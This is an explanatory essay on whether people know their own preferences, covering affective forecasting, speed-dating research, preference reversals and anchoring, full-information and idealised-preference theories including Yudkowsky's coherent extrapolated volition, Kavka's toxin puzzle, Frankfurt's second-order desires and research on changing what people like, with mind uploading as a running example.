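Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask the questions. Before an election, a researcher might ask voters how they will feel if their candidate loses, and afterwards ask how they feel in general. Voters may take the first question to mean how they will feel about the loss. When Levine's team asked about those feelings both times, the forecasts were fairly accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies with unambiguous questions. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes the impact bias as still under debate.

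The literature may also give a skewed picture of how well people predict their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reports that some studies find people underestimate their future feelings and others find they predict them accurately, although 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, add that researchers have often studied specific, rare events, such as election results, rather than daily life.

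Whether people rank their options correctly depends less on the size of their errors than on whether the errors differ between the options. Suppose someone overestimates by a tenth how much they would enjoy both life as an upload and another forty years in their body. They would still rank the two correctly. The young academics were wrong about how much tenure would matter, but that doesn't show they were wrong to prefer it. Someone would get the ranking wrong if, for example, they vividly imagined losing the taste of food and hardly thought about the frailty of old age. An enthusiast for uploading could make the opposite mistake by imagining the first week of perfect memory and not the thousandth.

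People might find it especially hard to predict how they would feel about being uploaded. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are "transformative", so people can't properly imagine them beforehand. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* tested this with a meta-analysis and found no systematic difference in accuracy between forecasts of transformative and ordinary experiences. This is only mildly reassuring about uploading, because prospective parents can ask millions of parents what it is like, while nobody has yet been uploaded.

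### What people say they want in a partner

Dating lets researchers compare what people say they want in a partner with what attracts them in person. Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, asked 163 students how much they valued physical attractiveness, earning prospects and a pleasant personality in a partner. Each student then met 9 to 13 people through speed-dating. The researchers calculated how strongly each quality predicted each student's attraction. If students know what they want, attraction should depend more on looks for those who say they value looks more.

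People's stated preferences mostly did not match the preferences they showed on the dates. Of 72 correlations between them, only two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative, which is about what chance alone would produce. Men had said they cared more about looks than women did, and women had said they cared more about earnings, but neither difference appeared in whom they were attracted to.

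Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy*, ran a much larger speed-dating study, with 1,145 people, and found some correspondence for four of nine traits. They also used simulations to show why a researcher who checks one trait at a time will find very little correspondence, even if people know exactly what they want. If attraction depends equally on 25 unrelated qualities, each accounts for only 4% of the variation in attraction. Someone who values ambition may therefore not be attracted to an ambitious date who is also rude and dull.

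In the largest study so far, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2024), Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries to rate 35 traits in an ideal partner and in a real partner or someone they might date. The researchers subtracted the average ratings to see whether each person's distinctive preferences predicted whom they liked. The match between these preferences and the partner's traits had an effect of 0.19, where 0 means no relationship. When the researchers also accounted for how well the partner fitted the average person's ideal, that fit had an effect of 0.34, and the effect of the individual match fell to 0.11. So people know roughly what is desirable in a partner, but know less about what is desirable to them in particular.

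For single traits, the average effect was 0.04. Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,475 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the original study, with 163 students, was very unlikely to detect it.

Even the figure of 0.19 may be too high, because participants described their own partners, and the experiment with the cold teacher suggests that liking someone improves your opinion of their other qualities. Zhao and colleagues also found a problem with measures that combine many traits. They shuffled the preferences in their data, so that a preference for intelligence might be paired with a rating of someone's face. Two of the combined measures still predicted attraction in all 50,000 shuffles. The type of measure that produced the 0.19 did better in this test, but it predicted nothing extra once the researchers accounted for each preference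 and rating separately.

The worldwide study did find some consistent errors. Being "a good lover" came 12th among the things people said they wanted, but it was the best predictor of how much they liked a partner. Women ranked three traits related to physical attractiveness an average of about 13 places too low, and men about six. Both overrated being a good listener. Some of these people may have been reporting their judgement rather than their attraction, as Nora does when she says she would have preferred water. They are wrong about their preferences only if they think they have described what attracts them.

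### Reversals and arbitrary prices

In the dating studies, researchers compared what people said with how they felt. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people can even give contradictory answers about the same two bets.

Suppose Carol can choose one of two bets. The safe bet has a 90% chance of paying £10, and the long shot has a 10% chance of paying £90. Each pays nothing otherwise, so both are worth £9 on average. Carol chooses the safe bet. Later, someone asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet if she owned it. She says £8 for the safe bet and £15 for the long shot.

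By her choice, Carol prefers the safe bet, but by her prices she prefers the long shot. If "≻" means "is better than" and "~" means "is exactly as good as", her answers imply

safe bet ≻ long shot ~ £15 ≻ £8 ~ safe bet.

So Carol's answers imply that the safe bet is better than itself, which is impossible. If she acts on all of them, she can lose money. A trader can sell her the long shot for £15, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for £8, leaving her with no bet and £7 less than she started with.

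Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 173 students with pairs of bets like these. Every time they chose the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) later put a higher price on the long shot. The researchers found similar reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by using real money and ruling out many possible flaws, but the reversals persisted.

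One explanation is that people focus on different things in the two tasks. When they choose, they think about their odds of winning. When they name a price, they start from the £90 prize, because both are amounts of money, and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1990 that the main cause was people overpricing the long shot.

If people work out what something is worth to them when asked, irrelevant information might affect their answer. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay that much for each product. Then they named the most they would pay. Students with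 numbers in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the bottom half.

But nearly all participants offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The paper calls such valuations coherent but arbitrary because the differences between items make sense, while the starting point depends on chance.

In a later experiment, Ariely offered to read poetry to his students. He asked some of them whether they would pay to listen and others whether they would listen if he paid them. When he then asked for their prices, the first group offered to pay him and the second group wanted payment. Both groups named higher prices for six minutes than for three, but the students apparently hadn't known whether they would enjoy listening.

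Attempts to repeat the pricing experiments have had mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no effect of random numbers in 2012. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment in which Ariely's team had paid people to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a much weaker effect. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof used a large sample and failed to shift the price people put on a bottle of wine. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. Random numbers do seem to move people's prices sometimes, but probably not often by as much as 57%, let alone 107%.

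### Did people misreport a preference or make one up?

Suppose Carol tells a researcher that she would never upload her mind, but says she would when the researcher words the question differently a few days later. She may have had a settled preference all along and misreported it once. Or she may have had no settled preference and formed one each time from whatever the question brought to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. In that case she didn't misreport anything either time, though she would be wrong to say she had always felt that way.

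The dating studies look most like misreporting. In Eastwick and Finkel's data, students' stated preferences stayed much the same over a month, and the different signs of attraction on the dates agreed with one another, but the stated preferences were unrelated to the attraction, as you would expect if people have stable tastes and a stable but mistaken theory about them. But in the worldwide study, differences between people in how much they cared about a given trait explained only about 3% of the variation in how much they liked someone. If hardly anyone cares about ambition much more than other people do, someone who says "I really value ambition" has little to be right or wrong about.

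Affective forecasting errors don't fit either description very well. The academics who were asked about tenure knew that they wanted it, but they overestimated how much it would affect their future happiness.

Construction better explains the stocking choices, since nobody could have had a settled preference between identical pairs. It also fits the poetry reading and the photograph swaps that people failed to notice. If you can't tell that someone has swapped your choice, you probably didn't have a strong preference to compare it with. The participants who noticed but kept quiet were being polite or thought they were playing along, so they had neither misreported a preference nor made one up.

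People often cite preference reversals as the clearest evidence that people construct their preferences, because no single ranking could produce both of Carol's answers about the bets. But she might have a settled preference for the safe bet and simply be bad at pricing it. Plott later suggested that people do have underlying preferences and discover them through practice and feedback. In support of this, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found in 1990 that most people who reversed stopped after losing money to the experimenters in a few rounds of trading. This shows that people can learn to be consistent, but not whether they were uncovering an old preference or forming a new one under pressure.

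On either view, a person who has never faced an option is more likely to be making up an answer. People who buy coffee every morning have had many chances to learn what they like, but nobody has learned from experience whether they like being an upload. Uploading also forces people to compare things they rarely have to trade against each other, such as a longer life, a familiar body and the company of their family. The same person might honestly say yes to "Would you like to go on living after your body fails?", which draws attention to death, and no to "Would you let a machine slice up your brain?", which draws attention to the cutting. Carol's answers changed in a similar way between choosing and pricing. Surveys could measure how much wording changes people's answers about uploading.

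The poetry experiment also suggests that consistency is weak evidence of a settled preference. Someone might prefer a well-tested procedure to a risky one, a hospital to a start-up, and a 99% chance of survival to a 60% chance. These answers fit together equally well whether the person started out thinking of uploading as a horror or as a gift. Ann refuses to upload whenever she thinks the chance of surviving is below 0.6. If someone had first asked her whether she would accept a chance of 0.2, she might have settled on 0.4 and felt equally sure.

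Some answers to unfamiliar questions reflect views people already hold, though. Most people have never had to decide whether to eat a neighbour's dog, but they don't need to construct a preference about it. Similarly, someone who has lived for decades by the belief that the body is sacred may already have a view that covers uploading, even if nobody has asked. People are more likely to construct a preference when their values conflict or when they haven't thought much about the subject. This applies equally to people who say they would upload tomorrow and people who say they never would. A researcher could test whether someone's answer is settled by asking in several ways, months apart. But a consistent answer could still be mistaken, as many of the speed-daters' answers seem to have been.

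## Is a person's real preference the one they would have if better informed?

Someone might give the same answer about uploading every year for forty years, then drop it after learning one new fact. Many philosophers would say that the old preference was a mistake, however steady it was. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives everyday cases that make this view tempting. A thirsty man no longer wants the liquid in a glass once he learns that it is poison. Someone who longs to see a man hanged loses the wish on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In both cases the new desire seems better than the old one, and the information seems to be the reason.

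The general idea is that a preference is mistaken if it wouldn't survive better conditions, such as full information and careful thought. A person's idealised preference is what they would prefer in those conditions. But most of the philosophers who developed this idea were trying to say what is good for a person, or what the person has reason to do. It takes a further argument to get from "you would want this if you knew more" to "this is what you really want".

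### Four versions of the test

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells an example by the philosopher Peter Railton. Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him feel worse, or that clear liquids would help. Is his desire for milk a mistake?

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), would put Lonnie through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Lonnie would think repeatedly, and as vividly as he could, about the relevant facts available in his day, with no therapist and nobody praising or scolding him. His desire for milk is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. A stubborn craving could therefore pass the test even if drinking the milk would be foolish. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes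 two readings of this test. Surviving it might make a desire rational, or it might only show that the desire was already rational.

Railton appeals instead to the advice of a better-informed self. In the definition that Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes, he gives an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete factual information, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. A fully informed Lonnie, for example, has no use for a map of the city, but he would want the actual Lonnie to look for one. He would also want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on this account Lonnie's desire for milk is an error, even if vivid thinking would never remove it.

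Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), asks what Lonnie would want himself to do in this situation if he were fully rational, which requires both true beliefs and desires that fit together. Suppose Lonnie knows exactly what the milk will do but doesn't mind because the cramps won't start until tomorrow, although he minds about tomorrow's pain in every other case. Smith could still call his desire for the milk a mistake because it clashes with his other desires. Smith also expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances, which Brandt and Railton don't assume.

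In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tries to say what an extremely powerful AI should do for people. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what someone wants in this sense their "volition". For harder questions, he imagines what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

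On this version, wanting the milk could be a mistake even if it were good for Lonnie. Suppose he wants it only because he is homesick, and he wishes he didn't turn to childhood comforts whenever he feels low. If he would lose the craving once he became the person he wants to be, it isn't part of his volition. In Yudkowsky's own example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

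In the proposal for AI, "coherent" means that the AI would act on wishes that many people's volitions strongly share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but that people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene over pizza toppings. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. Yudkowsky considered the essay out of date within days, though the later Arbital article keeps the main idea.

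### Is the informed preference the real one?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good for people should care what those people would want if better informed. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it seems those desires can't be mistaken, unless some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, as realists about value believe.

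Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that people can be right or wrong about what their options are like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream they like best might rinse their mouth between flavours and change the order of tasting. These precautions make sure that they are judging the ice cream rather than a lingering taste such as toothpaste, without assuming that one flavour is the correct favourite. Similarly, Sobel thinks that a desire based on a false picture of something is not a desire for it as it really is. He suggests that this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really" want the thing they got.

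This is a good answer to Enoch, but Sobel also grants that a misinformed person has the desire in the ordinary sense. Lonnie does want milk, and like the traveller on the wrong train, he isn't mistaken about what he wants.

So an idealised preference is not one that the person already has but has failed to notice. It might still deserve more weight than their actual preference, though critics have questioned this too.

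### Why listen to the adviser?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that a fully informed adviser would have any authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, describes someone who freely points out his friends' faults. To understand fully what this is like for the friends, his adviser would need empathy that the man himself may lack. The adviser might want him to be gentler, but it isn't clear why he should care, just as it isn't clear why someone who hates chocolate should order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

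Railton's version handles the pie case, since the adviser knows that the actual person hates chocolate and wouldn't want them to have it. It handles the case of the blunt friend less well, because the adviser's new sympathy may affect what he wants for the blunt man as well as what he wants for himself.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among the things that motivate them. If the blunt man already wishes he were kinder, the adviser isn't imposing a stranger's values on him. But this reply doesn't seem to help if he has no such wish.

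An informed self would be easier to trust as an adviser if there were limits on what it could know or recommend. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account that gave the person only the information they are capable of having. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can reasonably want me to want something only if it could reliably convey to me the information I would need. Beth puts a low value on being silicon, and on Shemmer's view her informed self shouldn't recommend that she upload if it can't explain the case to her.

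### Comparing lives

A fully informed adviser also has to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that no single viewpoint could contain all this experience, though he later defended idealisation against Enoch in 2009.

If the adviser lives through the possible lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how the later ones seem. For example, Sobel writes in his later article that someone who has already had many first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, the earlier lives no longer have this effect, but the adviser may judge the same two lives differently at different times, and nothing shows which judgement to trust.

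Rosati has a similar worry about character. She mentions choices between a religious and a secular life, and between the arts and business. People come to value different things depending on which they choose. As Norlin explains Rosati's argument, an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality with which to prefer either. Forty more years in a body might be just as hard to compare with forty years as an upload.

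Several writers think these arguments rest on too strict a standard. In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. He also describes two theses that defend such advisers. In one, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a roughly accurate ranking, as people do with ice cream. In the other, Anton Tupa thinks the adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

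These replies are probably enough for easy comparisons. People can see that a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings without having lived through both. For harder comparisons, a commenter on Gwern's outline proposed that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for that person. This seems plausible, but it means there may be no answer to which life the person would "really" prefer.

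### Which idealised self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that "better informed" doesn't pick out a single version of a person, using cases like this one. Suppose a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, would turn an altruist into an egoist if she read it now. It is unclear whether she would have to read it to count as fully informed. Even if she would, two versions of her could know the same facts and want different things, because one read the novel first and never recovered from it, while the other read it last, after thirty years of working for a charity, and found it silly.

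We could say that one of them went through the better process, but then we need a way to tell which process is better. Carlsmith considers three. The first is to look for a process that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but even with all the facts, the altruist would still have to decide how to weigh loyalty against fairness, and whether to trust her feelings in a calm mood over her feelings in a passionate one.

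Another option is to use whichever process of reflection the person now favours, but she may be torn between several or favour a bad one. It's also odd to give her present opinion about reflection priority over all her other values, when those values could give her reason to change it. If her favourite method led her to stop loving her children, she could reasonably distrust the method because of that.

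The remaining option is to idealise a person's preferences by the process she would choose after idealisation. This is circular, because we need to know which process to use before we can find out what she would choose. It also rules out very little, since a brainwashed person may be delighted to have been brainwashed.

One reply is that the processes might all produce similar preferences. Carlsmith accepts that possibility and says even partial agreement would be useful. For example, if hardly any plausible version of a person wants to spend their life eating bricks, doing so is a mistake for them. But where the informed versions disagree, he thinks the person has to choose which of them to follow, and in choosing partly creates their own values instead of discovering them. Even if all the versions agreed, he says, the person could still refuse to follow them.

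Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "muddle" for how far they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. When there is too much of either, he thinks the AI should stop rather than guess. That is sensible, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, because a designer must first choose how to extrapolate, and a poor method might produce wishes with little spread or muddle.

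### Correcting a preference and altering it

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) would avoid these problems by doing without idealised desires. He observes that philosophers who think well-being consists in getting what you desire now mostly mean what you would desire in some hypothetical situation. He thinks they had two reasons for this, neither of them good. They wanted to explain what goes wrong when a desire rests on a false belief, but he argues that actual desires can explain that. They also thought that a desire counts for less if a false belief caused it, and he sees no reason to accept this.

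Lonnie's actual desires might be enough to explain his mistake. He wants to feel better, and he wants milk because he thinks it will help. We can say that he has chosen the wrong means to something he already wants, without imagining a fully informed Lonnie. This also explains why advice about clear liquids should matter to him. Railton himself says in *Moral Realism* (1986) that people readily see the force of being shown that an action would serve their own ends.

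A hypothetical cellist illustrates the other claim. He took up the cello because he wrongly believed that his grandfather had played it, but twenty years later he loves it for its own sake. When he learns the truth, he goes on playing. His desire came from a false belief but no longer depends on it, so the desire needs no correction.

Ann, the doubter, illustrates the difference between correcting a preference and altering it. She values surviving as an upload at 100, staying in her body at 60, and not surviving at 0. If she thinks uploading has a 0.5 chance of working, it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to her, which is less than 60, so she refuses.

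An engineer now shows her good evidence that the chance is 0.8. Uploading is then worth 80 to her, so she accepts. Her values haven't changed, so her change of mind is a correction.

Suppose instead that nobody tells Ann anything new about the chance, but she spends a year among people who despise the body and comes to value staying in hers at only 40. Uploading is still worth 50 to her, which is now enough for her to accept. She gives the same "yes" as she did to the engineer, but her friends have changed her preference without correcting any error. A year of dancing and gardening can likewise put an enthusiast off uploading.

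Real cases are often less clear because an experience can inform someone and change them at the same time. Sobel has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Trying it would teach him how it tastes to him, and he could hardly complain that it had made him a different person. Carlsmith's example of a machine that produces bliss is harder to judge. Regular users come to think that time in the machine is the best thing in life, but they would say so whether they had discovered how good it is or become addicted.

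Brandt's test has this problem as well. Someone who spends every evening for a month vividly picturing a machine slicing up their brain may lose all interest in uploading, while someone who spends the month picturing their last years in a nursing home may become keen on it. Both are picturing things that could really happen, but the repetition may change their preferences more than the information does.

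It helps to ask whether the change depends on a particular claim about the option, and whether the person would change back if that claim proved false. Ann would go back to refusing if she learned that the engineer's figures were wrong. A method is also suspicious if it could have persuaded her of the opposite. But that can't be a strict rule, since people come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few would call this brainwashing.

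### When can anyone say "you really want something else"?

Zhuang imagines David, who is alone and miserable abroad and about to turn on a radio that has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. A friend might say that David really wants to be at the festival. If David already loves music, that is reasonable, and he will probably go when he hears about it. But David may not care for music, and the friend may mean that he would become a fan after the right experiences. Zhuang doubts that this gives David, as he is now, a reason to go.

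That may be slightly too strict, because "try it, you might like it" is often good advice. But it is about what David could come to enjoy, and he can turn it down without being wrong about what he wants.

If a friend thinks Ann refuses to be uploaded because she has her facts wrong, the friend can tell her the facts. If she then changes her mind, the friend was right about her. If Beth understands the same facts and still refuses, that is good evidence that her refusal didn't depend on that mistake. The friend may predict that Beth would agree after ten more years of argument, or after becoming an upload, but that prediction is about someone Beth might become, and she can ask why that person should decide for her. Someone who wants to be uploaded can ask the same question of relatives who are sure he would choose to stay human if he were wiser.

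Yudkowsky sets a similar limit for people, though not for his imagined AI. He measures the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks a helpful friend should keep to short distances, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's own good. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend should accept their decision, with exceptions such as parents and young children.

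Fred does need to have heard the argument. Yudkowsky describes another Fred, who refuses to consider that box A might be empty but would still be indignant to find nothing in it. A friend can fairly tell this Fred that his wishes conflict, and can refuse to help with a choice that looks disastrous. Yudkowsky thinks a genie hasn't helped Fred if it warns him that his wish is deadly and then grants it because he insists. But the genie could refuse because the wish would kill Fred, without claiming that Fred secretly wants something else.

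## How much control do people have over what they prefer?

Suppose Beth's husband has uploaded and wants her to join him. She accepts that the procedure works, but she still puts life as a silicon upload at 40 and life in her body at 60, and she wishes she didn't. "I can't help what I prefer," she tells him. Whether she is right depends on what she means, because people call a preference "fixed" when:

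- they can't change it just by deciding to,
- it stays the same over time,
- new information doesn't move it, or
- no process of any kind could change it.

A preference that no process could change couldn't be changed by deciding, waiting or learning. Otherwise, a preference can be fixed in one of these senses but not in another. A hungry man can't stop wanting lunch by deciding to, but he won't want it an hour after he has eaten. Ann, who doubts that uploading works, might refuse it for forty years and then accept within an hour of seeing better survival figures. A man who is afraid of spiders may know that the one in the bath is harmless and still prefer not to wash. More facts about spiders won't help him, but therapy that gradually brings him closer to them may well help.

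Almost any human preference could change. Illness, age and drugs alter tastes that people thought were permanent. Beth may be right that she can't drop her preference at will, that she has had it since she was a girl, and that facts about uploading make no difference to it. She could still lose it after five years of talking to her husband on a screen.

### Wanting something because wanting it would pay

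In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a brain scanner finds, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after you've been paid.

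The money is harder to earn than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. You will therefore have no reason to drink and a very good reason not to, and you know this tonight. If you plan to intend now and change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids workarounds such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Telling yourself "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches presumably won't register on the scanner as an intention.

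Kavka explains this by treating an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. He compares intentions to beliefs, which evidence constrains in the same way. *Reasons to Intend* distinguishes more generally between standard reasons for an attitude, such as evidence for a belief, and non-standard ones, such as a prize for having the belief. Pascal's wager gives a non-standard reason to believe in God, the possible reward, and someone who finds the wager convincing may still be unable to believe on the spot. They can instead try to acquire the belief gradually, by going to church more often and spending less time arguing with atheists.

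The puzzle carries over to preferences. Suppose the billionaire offers Beth a million if the scanner finds at midnight that she would rather upload than stay in her body. She needn't upload. Say the money is worth 30 points to her. If he were paying her to upload, uploading would be worth 40 + 30 = 70, which is more than 60, and she would prefer it. That would be a derived preference, and there is nothing mysterious about it. But he is paying her to have the preference, so if she wins the money she will keep it whatever she then does:

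uploading = 40 + 30 = 70

staying in her body = 60 + 30 = 90.

The gap is still 20 points, so the offer gives Beth a reason to wish she preferred uploading, but no reason to prefer it.

Preferring at will seems even harder than intending at will. People form intentions all the time by making decisions. A patient who decides to have a tooth out then intends to, although he may not want it at all. Beth could decide to walk into the scanning room tomorrow. She would control that choice, but she couldn't stop dreading the scanner just by deciding to, and her judgement about which life is better would still depend on the reasons she sees for each.

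Some philosophers think people can form the intention to drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes the view that they can't as widely but not universally held. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it can be rational to carry it out, so a clear-headed person could earn the million by intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, replies that a rational intention doesn't make the act rational. Even if Gauthier is right about sticking to a plan, it doesn't follow that people can want things at will, because someone can stick to the plan and drink the toxin while hating it.

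### Wanting to want

Beth prefers her body and wishes she didn't. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires "second-order" and made them central to his account of what it is to be a person. His best-known example is a drug addict who craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. If she takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thought, her will isn't free. Another addict is delighted with the same craving and would try to get it back if it began to fade. Neither addict can simply decide to stop craving the drug, but only the unwilling one has cause to complain about it.

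Frankfurt later used the term "volitional necessity" for cases where people can't bring themselves to do something because of what they care about. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she can't go through with it. She wouldn't want to be able to, and she doesn't regard her love as an outside force that has beaten her, as the unwilling addict regards the craving.

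So someone who says "I could never upload" might be complaining about an attachment they want to lose or declaring one they want to keep. Beth, who misses her husband, would take a pill that ended her attachment to living tissue. Her sister might have exactly the same attachment, and be just as unable to want otherwise, but be horrified by the pill because she would see it as an attack on her.

Beth disowns her attachment, but that may not mean it isn't really hers. Critics of Frankfurt asked why a desire should count as what a person really wants just because it is about another desire. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) uses three stories to explain a different problem, raised by experiments on how people think about the "true self".

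In one story, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In another story, Sandra is repelled by heroin and wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion as firmly as she rejected the craving, but people tend to think that the aversion does belong to her true self. According to Knobe, this is because people assume that someone's true self draws them towards what is good, and they think heroin is bad.

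The remaining story removes this influence by having Sandra choose between two university subjects, neither of which seems better than the other. She stays up at night reading about subject A, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she ought to study B and wishes she could stop wanting A. Knobe reports that most people then go against the traditional view and see her desire to study B, which she endorses on reflection, as less part of her true self than her desire to study A.

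These findings are about what ordinary people say, so they don't refute Frankfurt's view of freedom. Sandra may be less free when she acts on a craving she rejects, whatever anyone thinks about her true self. But the findings are a good reason to be careful about telling someone "that isn't the real you". Someone who thinks uploading is a wonderful opportunity will probably see Beth's wish to join her husband as the real Beth and her attachment to her body as foreign to her, while someone who thinks uploading is a kind of suicide will probably see the reverse. Both may be mistaking their opinion of uploading for knowledge of Beth.

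### Changing a preference indirectly

A person who can't change a preference by deciding to might still be able to do things that change it. Psychologists have studied several influences on liking, and most have modest effects.

Repeated exposure is one way to change what people like. In 1968 Robert Zajonc found that people came to like unfamiliar things, such as nonsense words, more after seeing them more often. Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments in 1989 and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Another way is evaluative conditioning, in which a researcher repeatedly shows something alongside pleasant or unpleasant things. A 2010 meta-analysis of 214 studies by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found an average difference in liking of 0.52 standard deviations, a medium effect by convention. Bornstein's correlation is equivalent to an effect of about the same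 size.

These experiments mostly used things that people had no strong feelings about beforehand. They make it plausible that a teenager who has only seen uploads in horror films will feel worse about uploading than one who grew up with an aunt who was happy as an upload. It's less clear that the results apply to a sixty-year-old with a settled dread of it. In *When is a mind me?*, Bensinger predicts that people who had grown up using teleporters would find them as unremarkable as doorways. He is probably right, but a commenter objected that he was favouring the view of people already used to teleporters over that of people with doubts. Familiarity might remove a confusion about the self, or it might just stop people from thinking about the question.

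Choosing may also change preferences. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call the two changes added together the "spread". The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose, and adjust their tastes to ease the discomfort. They may instead infer what they like from what they remember choosing, as a shopper might decide she likes a shampoo because she bought it last time.

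Researchers used Brehm's design for half a century before anyone noticed a serious flaw in it. The objection comes from Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating needn't be equally liked. Say a man's true liking for one poster is 6.4 and for another is 7.6, but on the day he rates both as 7. When he has to choose, he will probably take the one he really likes more. If his errors average out to zero, his second ratings will tend towards 6.4 and 7.6. The expected spread is then

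(7.6 − 7) − (6.4 − 7) = 1.2,

although he has liked both posters exactly as much as before throughout. His choice has revealed his preference and hasn't changed it.

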